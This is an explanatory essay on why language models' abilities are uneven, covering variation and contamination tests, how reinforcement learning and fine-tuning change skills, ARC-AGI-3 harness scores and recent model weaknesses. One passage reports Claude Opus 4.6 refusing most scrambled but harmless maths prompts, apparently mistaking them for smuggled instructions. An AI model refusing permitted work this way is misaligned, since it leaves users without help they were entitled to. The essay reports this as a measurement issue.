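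Accuracy fell for every model, by more than 65% for Phi-3-mini and substantially for o1-preview. First showing a model eight solved versions of the same question without the extra clause mostly did not help. The errors suggest that the models had learned to turn every number in a word problem into an operation, which works on ordinary school exercises because they rarely contain irrelevant numbers.

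GSM-NoOp is a weaker variation test, because a distracting clause may make a problem harder for people too, and the study does not compare the models' scores with human scores. The researchers also lengthened some templates by adding conditions, such as a discount on a phone bill. Accuracy fell with each addition, but the longer versions need more work, so the fall could simply reflect greater difficulty.

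### New questions and leaked ones

Filling in a template can't test how a model does on a problem with a new story. For *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) had people write a new test, GSM1k, in the style of GSM8K and without help from language models. Of 2,108 draft problems, 1,205 remained after checks for correctness and a selection step that matched the size of the answers to GSM8K's.

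Three checks indicate that GSM1k and GSM8K are about equally hard. People asked to pick the one GSM1k problem out of five succeeded 21.83% of the time, where guessing gives 20%. Other people solved as many problems as they could in 15 minutes, averaging 4.07 from GSM8K and 4.36 from GSM1k. GPT-2 and GPT-NeoX-20B, whose training data predates GSM8K, also scored about the same on both. So if a model does clearly worse on GSM1k, the reason isn't that the questions are harder.

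Scores fell by up to 8% on the new test. Nearly all the Phi and Mistral models did worse, while the GPT, Claude and Gemini models of mid-2024 showed little or no drop. These scores concern overfitting to an evaluation, which is different from overfitting in the statistical sense. Even the models whose scores fell had done more than memorise answers. Phi-2, a small model, lost 6% but still solved more than half of the new problems.

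Zhang and colleagues checked for contamination directly by measuring the probability each model assigned to the text of the GSM8K test questions. Models that assigned a higher probability tended to have larger drops in score, with a rank correlation of about 0.6. This suggests that leaked questions explain part of the drop. But leaks do not always inflate a score. Mistral Large was the only Mistral model that did equally well on both tests, and its developer is unlikely to have removed leaked questions from the training data of that model alone. The researchers think it more likely that a strong enough model can solve such problems whether or not it has seen some of them.

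The probability check needs access to a model's probabilities, which many commercial services don't provide. It could also miss a question that leaked in translation or in other words. Nezhurina and colleagues instead compared a published question with an unpublished relative. Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out in June 2024, a month after they had published the Alice problem, and solved nearly all its versions. It did much worse on a question that was not yet public, in which Alice has a brother called Bob. She has 3 sisters, he has 6 brothers, and the model must work out how many brothers she has. (The answer is 7, because Bob counts too.)

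They then fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on the published problem. Its accuracy rose from about zero to nearly 100% on most versions of that problem but stayed poor on the related problem. A leak can therefore produce the pattern they saw in Claude, though this does not prove that one did. A month is a short time for a question to reach a model's training data, and the related problem may be harder because it involves two people's siblings.

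Both grade-school tests now reveal little about the strongest models. In *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.4 got 97 of 100 original GSM8K questions right without reasoning and 96 with it. Those questions have been public since 2021, so the scores do not show how it would do if the numbers were changed or an irrelevant clause were added. GSM1k may no longer be new to models either, since Zhang and colleagues committed to publishing it by June 2025.

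### Scrambled competition problems

The best evidence against fragile pattern matching in frontier models comes from a test with much harder mathematics. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) changed the text of the AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 problems in 13 ways, leaving the numbers, logic and answers alone. Some changes replaced words, for example using "most" to mean "least", or inserted a redundant "not not". Others reversed the order of sentences, words or letters, for example turning "the least prime" into "eht tsael emirp". Three mixed in the text of a second problem, and four arranged the text in a grid pattern, such as a zigzag or a snake. The prompt explained how to undo every change except the "not not".

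The average losses over the 13 changes varied enormously:

| Model | Average loss of accuracy |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 8% |
| Qwen3-30B | 47% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 52%, mostly through refusals |

The open-weight models' performance fell by up to 54% on average, and some models fell to zero on particular changes. They did fairly well when words had new meanings but badly when the change broke words into separate letters. A model receives scrambled letters as an unfamiliar sequence of tokens.

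A model has to decode the text before it can start on the problem, and failure at either stage gives a wrong answer, so the open-weight models' results don't show that mathematical reasoning itself is fragile. Golikov and colleagues describe the decoding as trivial for a person with pen and paper, but they report no human scores. They also counted any reply that reached the 32,000-token limit as a failure. On text arranged around the edge of a rectangle, Nemotron-7B wrote 27,000 tokens on average and got no answers right, so many of its replies may have been cut off.

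In a further experiment, the researchers removed the decoding step. They asked the models to solve several unaltered problems in one reply and scored only the last solution. All the open-weight models did worse on a problem when it came after others than when it came alone, while the frontier models were less affected. Part of the drop in performance on scrambled text may therefore come from the long stretch of decoding before the solution.

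These doubts matter less for GPT-5.4, whose performance held up, because any added difficulty would have lowered its score. Its ability to solve competition problems clearly does not depend on seeing them in their usual form. This is strong evidence against any account in which frontier models succeed only when the wording is familiar.

It does not rule out memorisation, however. Both sets of problems were public before the test, and a successful decoding restores the original statement exactly, so a model that had memorised the problem could then recall the solution. Ruling this out would require changing the numbers as well or using unpublished problems. Gemini 3.1 Pro was also not fully resilient to changes in layout. It solved 99% of the AIME 2024 problems when the text snaked along the rows of a grid and 65% when it snaked down the columns, although the two layouts contain the same information.

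A single accuracy figure can be misleading, as the results for Claude Opus 4.6 show. According to Golikov and colleagues, the model declined most of the prompts that involved rearranging symbols, perhaps because its safety training led it to treat scrambled text as an attempt to smuggle in forbidden instructions. These refusals are a real failure for users, but they are hardly evidence about the model's mathematical ability.

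### Typing errors

A much milder change did more harm to GPT-5.4. Zhu and colleagues altered one character in a tenth of the words in each question. In one condition they replaced a letter with its neighbour on the keyboard, and in the other they swapped two adjacent letters, as in "porblem". These are GPT-5.4's scores on 100 GSM8K questions:

| | Clean text | Neighbouring key | Swapped letters |
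|---|---|---|---|
| Without reasoning | 97% | 93% | 82% |
| With reasoning | 96% | 87% | 73% |

This result is consistent with the one on scrambled competition problems, which are harder and much less readable, because there the prompt explained the change and the model could undo it perfectly. Random typing errors come with no explanation, and some destroy information. If a swap turns 48 eggs into 84 eggs, the question has a different correct answer, and a model that solves it properly is marked wrong.

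In the four open-weight models that Zhu and colleagues studied most closely, 77% of previously correct answers became wrong when a swap affected a number, compared with 33% when it did not. They define their typing errors as changes that preserve the intended meaning, but the swaps that affected numbers do not meet that definition. The 33% figure shows that errors in words alone disrupt small models, but it does not show how much of GPT-5.4's drop came from altered numbers.

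The location of the errors mattered in another experiment too. Zhu and colleagues took versions of GSM8K problems that included an irrelevant sentence, and swapped letters either in that sentence or in the parts needed for the solution. The open-weight models lost 21.0 points when the errors were in the necessary parts. They lost 2.5 points, which may be chance, when the errors were in the irrelevant sentence, so messy text alone did little harm.

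They also conclude that reasoning makes typing errors more damaging. The table supports this only weakly, because the 9-point gap between 82% and 73% has a standard error of about 6 points with 100 questions. Across their four tests, neighbouring-key errors lowered scores by 14.7 points with reasoning and 9.3 without it. That is more suggestive, though a model that reasons carefully from a wrong number would also score badly.

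### What a sound test needs

Repeating a question measures only how reliably a model solves that question, so testers need more questions to find out how far the result extends. To separate a true accuracy of 90% from one of 80% by two standard errors, a test needs about 100 independent questions in each version. Separating 90% from 85% takes about 350. Testers need fewer if they compare each question with its own variant, because differences in difficulty between questions then partly cancel out.

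Equal difficulty is something to measure, since an equal number of steps does not guarantee it. Zhang and colleagues also matched the size of the answers, because earlier work had found that models do worse with larger numbers. The best check is to give people both versions. The quantity of interest is then how much more the model loses than people do:

(model on original − model on variant) − (people on original − people on variant)

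For the riddles that Fascendini and colleagues altered, this is (84.9 − 50.7) − (50.5 − 80.5) = 64.2 points.

When scoring, a tester should record refusals, replies cut off by a length limit and answers in the wrong format separately from wrong answers. If a model refuses half the questions and gets 90% of the rest right, its overall score is 45%, which doesn't show how often it refuses or how accurate its answers are. The 90% may also overstate its ability if the questions it refused were harder. Zhang and colleagues found that the usual software stopped replies at 256 tokens, before some models had finished, so they raised the limit to 1,000. Reading a sample of badly formatted answers by hand did not change their main findings.

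### Telling the explanations apart

A test that takes all this into account can proceed in four steps.

1. Choose questions that the model usually gets right. Before testing any variants, estimate how familiar each question is, for example from how much of it the model can recite or how often similar ones occur in open training data.
2. Write one set of variants with new names and numbers in the same familiar setting, and another with the same logic in a rare setting. Keep them unpublished. Drop any that people find harder than the originals, and add a control question for each basic operation.
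3. Put every question to the model several times in separate conversations, and count refusals, cut-off replies and format errors apart from wrong answers.
4. Compare the results with the table.

| Result | What it favours |
|---|---|
| Accuracy falls as soon as the numbers change, and the wrong answers are often the answers to the originals | Memorisation |
| Accuracy holds with new numbers in a familiar setting but falls in a rare one, and the wrong answers would suit a familiar problem | Pattern matching |
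| Accuracy holds in both sets, however rare the setting | Genuine generalisation, within the range tested |
| Accuracy swings between versions, but not in line with familiarity | A method that depends on surface details for some other reason |
| Accuracy also falls on the control questions, or people's accuracy falls as much | None of these, because the model lacks a basic skill or the variants are harder |

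## Why further training raises some abilities and not others

The results of a variation test apply only to the model tested. The next model has usually had further training, and it often passes questions that the last one failed. The training may have extended the coverage, so that the model can now answer these questions by substitution. Or the model may have acquired a method that also works on questions unlike those in the new training. Either change raises the score on the original questions, so telling them apart requires testing the model on questions that the new training left out.

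### What each kind of training changes

More pretraining text extends coverage directly, because it contains more expressions in more contexts. A bigger network did not make up for having less text in Chang and colleagues' experiments, where the need for data grew about as fast in large networks as in small ones.

Supervised fine-tuning continues next-token prediction on a chosen set of examples, usually questions with worked answers. Every token of the worked answer is a target, so the model can learn a way of answering that it would never have produced by itself.

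Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards supplies no worked answers, only the automatic check's verdict on the model's own attempts. Common versions compare several attempts at the same problem. Leaving out a scaling factor,

advantage = reward for this attempt − average reward for all attempts at the problem

Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a problem and one is right. The average reward is 1/8, so the right attempt has an advantage (its reward minus the average) of 7/8 and each wrong one has −1/8. Training makes the right attempt more likely and the wrong ones less likely. If all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

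This kind of training therefore depends on what the model can already do some of the time. If each attempt has a 5% chance of success, a group of eight attempts will include at least one success 34% of the time. If the chance is 0.1%, that figure falls to less than 1%.

### Counting what a model can reach

To measure what a model can do some of the time, researchers use pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, then

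pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

With a 2% success rate per attempt, the chance that 256 attempts all fail is 0.98^256, or about 0.6%, so pass@256 is about 99%.

Training can raise pass@1 and lower pass@256 at the same time. Here are two imaginary models on the same 100 problems:

| | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| Before training: 2% chance on every problem | 2% | 99% |
| After training: always solves 60, never solves the other 40 | 60% | 60% |

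The second model is far more useful to someone who asks each question once, but the first can reach more of the problems.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found a milder version of this pattern in real models. They compared models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. Most were Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a mathematics benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 points with 128 attempts. Over one training run, the success rate on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% with a single attempt, but the share solved at least once in 256 attempts fell.

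"Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?" concludes that reinforcement learning mostly makes a model more likely to produce solutions that its base model could already reach. Distillation, which is fine-tuning on a stronger model's solutions, had a different effect. A model distilled from DeepSeek R1 solved more problems than its base model for every number of attempts per problem shown in the paper's plots.

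A base model could also reach a right answer by luck. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would have a 64% chance of including the right one. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning on the AIME problems that the models solved least often. The base model had at least one sound solution for five of the six problems they could judge, and the trained model had one for four of six. The sample is small, but the same pattern appeared in programming, where a guess is very unlikely to pass all the tests.

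Pass@k cannot show that an ability is absent. A model that succeeds once in 10,000 attempts has a pass@256 of only 2.5%. Training that raised its success rate to 50% would appear to create a new ability, although the base model could already succeed occasionally. Yue and colleagues also studied the training methods of early 2025, on subjects that pretraining had covered heavily, so their results cannot show what longer training on less familiar tasks would do.

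### Longer training and wider search

In 2025, researchers at NVIDIA reported that longer training with a method called ProRL extended the range of problems a model could solve. In *BroRL*, Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025) report that a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained this way stopped improving after about 3,000 steps. They then continued its training with 512 attempts per problem instead of 16. If each attempt has a 0.1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success is 1.6% with 16 attempts and 40% with 512.

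| | Mathematics | Code | Reasoning puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| After 3,000 steps | 61.7 | 52.0 | 61.3 |
| Continued with 16 attempts | 62.0 | 52.7 | 61.5 |
| Continued with 512 attempts | 63.0 | 54.2 | 63.1 |

The gains are small but suggest that too few attempts had caused part of the plateau. They don't test the claim by Yue and colleagues, because the main results compare two ways of continuing the training. Testing it would require comparing the trained model with the original base model over many attempts.

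### Experiments with known pretraining

Nobody outside the companies knows exactly what these base models learned in pretraining. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (a different Yue) avoided this problem in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) by training 100-million-parameter models from scratch on word problems that needed 2 to 10 arithmetic operations. A solution counted only if every step was right, so lucky guesses were very unlikely to pass.

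On problems of these lengths, reinforcement learning raised pass@1 but not pass@128, as Yue and colleagues found. But when the researchers trained the model on longer problems with 11 to 14 operations, which it could occasionally solve, pass@128 rose even on problems with 15 to 20, which the base model had almost never solved. Training on problems that were already familiar or far too hard did not produce this gain. This suggests that the two sides of the dispute were describing problems of different difficulty.

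A second experiment moved the same arithmetic to a new setting, for example from animals in a zoo to teachers in a school. Half of the reinforcement learning problems used the new setting. The model still failed to transfer its skills there if the new setting had made up 0% or 0.1% of the pretraining data. If 1% of the pretraining data had been simple two-operation problems in the new setting, the model could learn to solve problems there with up to 20 operations.

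This suggests that broad pretraining might help later training by supplying simple examples to build on. However, the 1% figure won't apply to large models. Very few subjects make up 1% of the internet, and a large model may need a much smaller share because it trains on far more text.

Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026), in *Select and Improve*, controlled which methods a model had learned. Their problems used arithmetic on the numbers 0 to 10, each represented by an arbitrary symbol. Some problems gave a starting number and asked for the result of several operations. Others gave the result and asked for the starting number. Working forwards suits the first kind, and undoing the operations one by one suits the second.

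The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B on forward solutions, backward solutions or a mixture, then applied reinforcement learning with longer problems. The model trained only on forward solutions levelled off at about 60%, and the one trained only on backward solutions at about 50%. The model trained on both exceeded 95%, mainly because it learned which method to use for which problem. It also became better at carrying out the methods. No model found a method absent from its fine-tuning examples. These were short runs on a small model with two methods to choose from, so they do not show that reinforcement learning can never produce a new one.

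Part of the dispute is about what counts as a new ability. Suppose a problem takes 20 steps and a model gets each step right half the time. Its chance of solving the problem is 0.5^20, about one in a million, and even 256 attempts will almost certainly fail. If training raises the accuracy of each step to 95%, the chance becomes 36%. Measured by pass@256, which counts a problem as solved if any of 256 attempts succeeds, the model has gained a new ability, although it has only become more reliable at steps it could already do. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning creates new abilities in this way.

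### From single skills to combinations

If only better steps mattered, practising each step separately should be enough. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this with operations on lists and other ways of storing data. A single-skill task might ask the model to insert 4 at position 2 of the list [1, 2, 3], counting from 0. A combined task might start from the result, [1, 2, 4, 3], and ask the model to delete the item at position 0 and then insert 5 at position 1, which gives [2, 5, 4, 3].

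Reinforcement learning on single operations improved those operations but brought little or no reliable gain on sequences. Training on sequences improved both. The results were similar for Qwen3-4B, OLMo 3 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, though the researchers tested the last two on only one kind of sequence. A model trained on single operations always starts from a correct list during training, but in a sequence it has to work from its own earlier results, so one mistake makes the later results wrong too.

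An earlier study, *OMEGA* (2025), found the same weakness in mathematics. Models trained on two skills separately could usually perform each one but not solve problems that needed both. When a problem required a different kind of strategy, accuracy usually stayed near zero.

Practice at combining problems transfers to longer combinations. *Composition-RL* (2026) trained models on pairs of problems in which the second required the answer to the first, then tested them on chains of three. An 8-billion-parameter model scored 73.7%, compared with 46.4% after ordinary reinforcement learning. Three other model sizes gained between 10 and 29 points. This is evidence of a transferable skill, but chains of three closely resemble the training problems, and the skill may be specific to carrying an answer from one problem to the next.

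Training a model on skills separately is sometimes enough for it to combine them. In *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025), Qwen3-4B learned to write programs that simulate moving objects. It solved 60–70% of problems that combined features it had practised separately, such as gravity and a moving box. According to the paper, code makes this easy because a program can often join two existing modules without new reasoning. The model's success rate stayed near zero on simulations with a qualitatively different kind of motion.

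### Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on changed rules

Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025), in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, compared two kinds of further training, supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, on tasks whose rules they could alter. In a card game, Llama-3.2-Vision-11B had to write an equation that combined four card values to make 24. The jack, queen and king all counted as 10 during training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. In a navigation task, the model learned to give compass directions such as "north" and then had to use relative ones such as "left".

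Both methods used the same amount of computation and started from the same model, which had already had some fine-tuning. The table shows accuracy under the changed rules, measured as the percentage of card games solved and the percentage of single navigation steps chosen correctly.

| | At the start | After more fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards, described in text | 11.5 | 3.4 | 15.0 |
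| Cards, shown as images | 11.2 | 5.6 | 14.2 |
| Navigation, described in text | 80.8 | 1.3 | 91.8 |
| Navigation, with images | 35.7 | 2.5 | 45.0 |

More fine-tuning made the model worse under the new rules in every case, while reinforcement learning made it better. The fall from 80.8% to 1.3% may be so steep because the model kept using the old compass directions, even though the prompt stated the new rule.

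The paper's title is still too general. After reinforcement learning, the model failed about 85% of the card games under the new rule, even though it received feedback on wrong answers and could try again. With only one round of checking, it gained about half a percentage point on the text version of the game. Reinforcement learning without earlier fine-tuning failed because the model's long, rambling answers earned no useful reward. It also could not fix a model that had been fine-tuned too far on one rule.

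The distilled model in Yue and colleagues' study shows that fine-tuning does not always narrow what a model can do. That model learned from a stronger model's varied solutions, while Chu and colleagues' examples all followed one rule. But reinforcement learning also had an advantage on the list operations. Models fine-tuned on correct worked steps did well at the trained lengths but much worse on longer problems, where models trained with reinforcement learning held up better.

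### Karpathy's account: what can be checked

The Decoder's *LLMs crush coding and math but choke on casual questions* reports Karpathy's argument that progress is uneven because reinforcement learning works best where it gets clear automatic feedback. A program can run tests on code thousands of times, but there is no similar test for good advice or a good essay. *SARL* (2026), which proposes a way of training without answer keys, likewise describes a "bottleneck of verifiability" in subjects where the right answer is ambiguous.

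Karpathy contrasts ChatGPT's free voice mode, which gets silly questions wrong, with OpenAI's paid coding system, which can spend an hour reorganising a large program. This is poor evidence for his account because the two products use different models. Progress is also harder to measure in writing than in code, so some of the apparent gap between the two may come from the measurements.

The mechanism is well supported, since reinforcement learning of this kind needs something to reward. But an automatic check is not enough to make a model good at a task. Programs in Befunge-98 are as easy to test as programs in Python, yet the models Sharma and Chopra tested solved very few problems in that rare and awkward language. The choice between walking and driving to a car wash is also easy to check. Someone also has to create the training problems, and the model has to solve some of them before it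 can learn.

Training that checks only the final answer also leaves the method unchecked. Zhang and colleagues found that rewarding correct intermediate steps as well as correct answers raised pass@1 by 4 to 5 points on problems longer than those in training. In their system, a program could verify every step, which is rarely possible outside mathematics and code.

### Sutskever's account: what developers choose to train

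In Patel's *Ilya Sutskever*, a November 2025 interview, Sutskever attributes the uneven gains to the tasks developers choose for training. He says that companies have teams who keep producing new reinforcement learning tasks, and that because developers want good scores at release, they "take inspiration from the evals", probably without meaning to.

Sutskever compares two students of competitive programming. One practises for 10,000 hours and learns every technique, while the other practises for 100 hours and also does well. He and Patel agree that the second student will probably have the better career, but Sutskever says that models resemble the first. He also says that models generalise dramatically worse than people, which matters because training for a benchmark would do little harm if the skills carried over to everything else.

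Sutskever offers this as a possible explanation, and he bases his description of the companies partly on what he hears. Developers don't publish full lists of their training tasks, so outsiders can't compare them with the benchmarks. The indirect evidence is mixed. In 2024, some model families did worse on new grade-school problems than on the well-known ones, but the leading models showed little or no drop.

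Some evidence for the claim about people is stronger. When Fascendini and colleagues removed the trick from riddles, people improved and the models got worse. Sutskever points out that a 15-year-old has learned from a tiny fraction of a model's data but avoids mistakes that models make. He and Patel discuss how much of this comparison depends on what evolution contributes to a child's ability to learn, but they don't settle the question.

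The two accounts often predict the same thing, because most popular benchmarks have answers that a program can check. They differ on tasks that are easy to check but that no benchmark covers. If progress depends mainly on whether answers can be checked, models should improve on these tasks nearly as fast as on benchmark tasks once developers train on them. If it depends on which tasks developers choose, and skills transfer poorly, models should lag on the tasks developers leave out.

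One reply to Sutskever is that developers could train on a much wider range of tasks. With enough variety, a shared method might become easier to learn than thousands of separate ones. The results on chained problems and longer arithmetic show some transfer even in small models. But in *OMEGA* and *RL Grokking Recipe*, transfer stopped where a problem needed a new kind of solution. All of these experiments used a far narrower range of tasks than frontier models are trained on, so they cannot show how much transfer broader training would produce.

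### Why a repaired failure can leave its cause in place

When a failure becomes famous, developers can add similar examples to the next round of training. Suppose a model that once recommended walking to the car wash now recommends driving. It may have learned to check what an errand requires, or only that the answer to car-wash questions is "drive". It would get the original question right in either case, so its correct answer is little evidence of which it learned.

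A related question that was left out of the training is a more informative test than the repaired question. Suppose a model that has learned the general method would answer the related question correctly 90% of the time, and one that has learned only the repair would do so 20% of the time. A correct answer is then 4.5 times as likely from the first model as from the second. On the repaired question, the chances might be 99% and 98%, so a correct answer would barely help the tester distinguish between them.

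Nezhurina and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama model on the Alice problem, but it still did badly on a closely related problem, so it had learned mainly to solve the one it was trained on. Similarly, the models that Coda-Forno and colleagues trained on facts stated in both directions appeared to store the two directions separately.

A higher average score can also hide a remaining weakness. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) studies a game in which a model combines given numbers to reach a target. After reinforcement learning, the models' skills did transfer: they could handle more numbers and expression shapes they had not seen in training. But they remained weak on expressions nested to the right, such as 3 × (8 − (2 + 1)), even compared with other expressions of the same depth.

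Repairs can also make a model look more reliable than it is. A model might get 1,000 equally common kinds of question wrong for the same underlying reason. If developers fix only the 50 kinds that people complain about, users will still meet 95% of the original failures, but testers who repeat the familiar examples will miss them.

To find out whether a repair extends beyond the questions used in training, testers need to set aside related questions before the new training begins. As in CORE-100, some should be ones where the old answer is still right, such as an errand that doesn't need the car. If the failure rate on these unseen questions also falls, the training has probably affected the cause. Developers could track this rate over many rounds of repairs, with fresh questions each time, to see whether separate fixes eventually produce a general method.

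## What the strongest models still get wrong, and the rival explanations

If separate repairs add up to a general method, the strongest models should do well on tasks nobody prepared them for. The most prominent test of this in 2026 was ARC-AGI-3, a set of 135 puzzle games from the ARC Prize Foundation. The player gets no instructions and has to work out what the controls do, what the goal is and how to reach it. People who had never seen the games solved all 135 between them.

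When ARC-AGI-3 came out in March 2026, no leading model reached 1%, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview came first with 0.37%. ARC Prize rescored the models in April, which put Claude Opus 4.6 first with 0.50%. In *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, Alberto reports later scores of 0.43% for GPT-5.5, 1.5% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2% in July, and GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7% on 3 September.

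These figures are not the share of games solved. The Decoder explains that each level earns

(human actions / model actions)²

up to a maximum of 1. If a person needs 10 actions and the model needs 20, the model gets 25% for that level. A score of 62.7% could come from a model that finishes every level with about 26% more actions than the person. It could also come from one that fails levels worth 37% of the marks and plays the rest as efficiently as the person.

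### Astra's two scores

A model plays through a harness, software that shows it the state of the game and carries out its moves. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports results for two harnesses. In the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes for itself. The Provider Adapter harness uses OpenAI features that preserve the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condense long conversations so that earlier work stays available.

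| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The Standard score depends on both learning a game and taking good notes about it. It is the better score for comparing models because the conditions are the same for every company's models. The Provider Adapter score shows how well Astra learns a game when its memory works as OpenAI designed it. This is closer to the human test, since people had no scratch pad but remembered their reasoning between moves.

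Memory affected Astra's score more than the amount of reasoning did. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 34 points higher in the Provider Adapter with reasoning effort set to none than in the Standard harness at maximum effort. If that setting does switch off hidden reasoning, there was little reasoning to preserve, and most of the gain probably came from keeping a better record of the game.

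Many news reports compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% that GPT-5.6 Sol scored in the Standard harness. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had argued that the official set-up held Sol back. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Sol scored 38.3% with preserved reasoning and condensed conversations. The like-for-like rise from Sol to Astra is therefore from 7.8% to 62.7% in the Standard harness and roughly from 38.3% to 99.9% with the provider's features. The second comparison is less certain because OpenAI ran Sol's test itself and may have used different games. OpenAI's title also describes a tripling, but 38.3% is nearly five times 7.8%.

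François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark, accepts general settings open to every user but not harnesses built for the test. People who build such a harness can put into it their own understanding of the tasks, which the test is supposed to measure in the model. With a handmade harness, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a known game and 0% on an unfamiliar one. Strands Agents reports that Claude Opus 5 scored 99.95% with the Strands harness, compared with an official score of 30.16%. The higher score is a vendor's figure for its own product, and it doesn't show how much of the result came from the model and how much from the harness.

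### How unfamiliar the games were

The format of ARC-AGI-3 was public before developers finished the later models, so they could have trained on similar games. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* describes a test of Claude Opus 5 on Witness, a private set of puzzle games kept by Guanghan Ning. Opus 5 scored 43.4 on Witness, about the same as Kimi K3 and Claude Fable 5. It improved on Opus 4.8, but by far less than it had on ARC-AGI-3.

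In a Witness game with common mechanics, Opus 5 stated the hidden rules before making its first move. In another, which combined rules in a less familiar way, it did worse than Opus 4.8. Ning thinks this pattern is consistent with training on games of the same genre, which would have extended the model's coverage. Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize replied that one bad game could be an isolated setback, since Opus 4.8 also beat Opus 5 on some ARC-AGI-3 games despite scoring much lower overall. Two games are too few to show which explanation is right. Nobody appears to have published a Witness score for Astra.

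Astra's notes are evidence that it did more than recognise a genre. It recorded where objects were, what each control did and the sequence of moves to make, in a shorthand it made up as it played. In one note, it recorded the turn number, the player's coordinates, the direction the player faced and that the player was carrying nothing. In a separate set-up that let it run code, Astra wrote a maze solver for one game, added rules for combat and moving patrols, and compared its predictions with what happened.

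Genuine generalisation requires working out rules from experience and then planning with them, and ARC Prize reports that Astra did this efficiently. In the Provider Adapter, on 96% of levels, it used fewer actions than the median person who completed that level. ARC Prize cautions that these games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most real situations, and does not claim that Astra has general intelligence.

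Progress in mathematics has been just as fast. FrontierMath is Epoch AI's collection of difficult mathematics problems, and Tier 4 is its hardest level. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026) reports a best score of about 5% at the July 2025 launch. OpenAI claims that Astra scores 98%. QbitAI reports that Astra solved 42 of the 43 problems in a corrected set (97.6%), and later solved the last problem no AI had solved. Epoch then declared the tier saturated, so it is no longer useful for measuring whether newer models are better. These results make it hard to argue that current models lack mathematical ability, but they are weak evidence about how models handle easy questions.

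### Failures in recent models

The best-known remaining failure is reading analogue clocks. In Stanford HAI's 2026 AI Index, the top model read them correctly about half the time, compared with about 90% for people. That result predates the autumn 2026 models. Nobody appears to have published a clock score for GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 4 Carbon or Claude Fable 5.2, so it is unknown whether they still fail.

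The same index also includes contrasting results from two benchmarks that don't require reading images of clock faces. R&D World reports that models reached 93% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, compared with 81.2% for expert validators. On PaperArena, which is closer to real research work, the best system scored 38.8%, compared with 83.5% for PhD-level experts.

Newer models also have uneven profiles. On 28 October, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) ranked Google's Gemini 4 Carbon first on its overall index. It led on four of the nine tests in the index, but several rivals did better on office-style knowledge work. The November scores in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* show that each model is weak in different places:

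| | Programming (FrontierSWE v2) | Business workflows (AutomationBench) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 69.9% | 51.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 65.5% | 41.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 61.2% | 53.9% |

Carbon is last in the first column and first in the second. But without human scores on the same tasks, a low score may only mean that a test is hard.

Factual recall is another weak point. Carbon has the best score on a test of knowledge and hallucination (making up facts), but that score is only 54 on a scale from −100 to +100, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026). Franzen's *Google unveils Gemini 4 Carbon, retaking the world's no. 1 spot* (2026) reports that Carbon hallucinates more often than Google's previous flagship, Gemini 4 Argon. Both reports can be right because a model that knows more facts can get a higher combined score even if it invents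 an answer more often when it doesn't know one.

Failures of judgement are harder to score. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) credits its newest models, released on 9 November, with solving two open problems in the physics of black holes. But Anthropic's safety report on Mythos 5.2, quoted in thezvi's *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, describes "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment" in a biology research exercise. The model cited papers that were only loosely relevant and overestimated the novelty of a minor variation on existing work.

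### A test of consistency from October 2026

Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, measured whether models' probability judgements agree with one another. Suppose a source is either careful or careless, and a model has to judge whether the source's claim is true. The model gives a 70% chance that the source is careful. It also says the claim is 90% likely to be true if the source is careful and 50% likely if not. By the law of total probability, it should then put the overall chance at

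0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 78%

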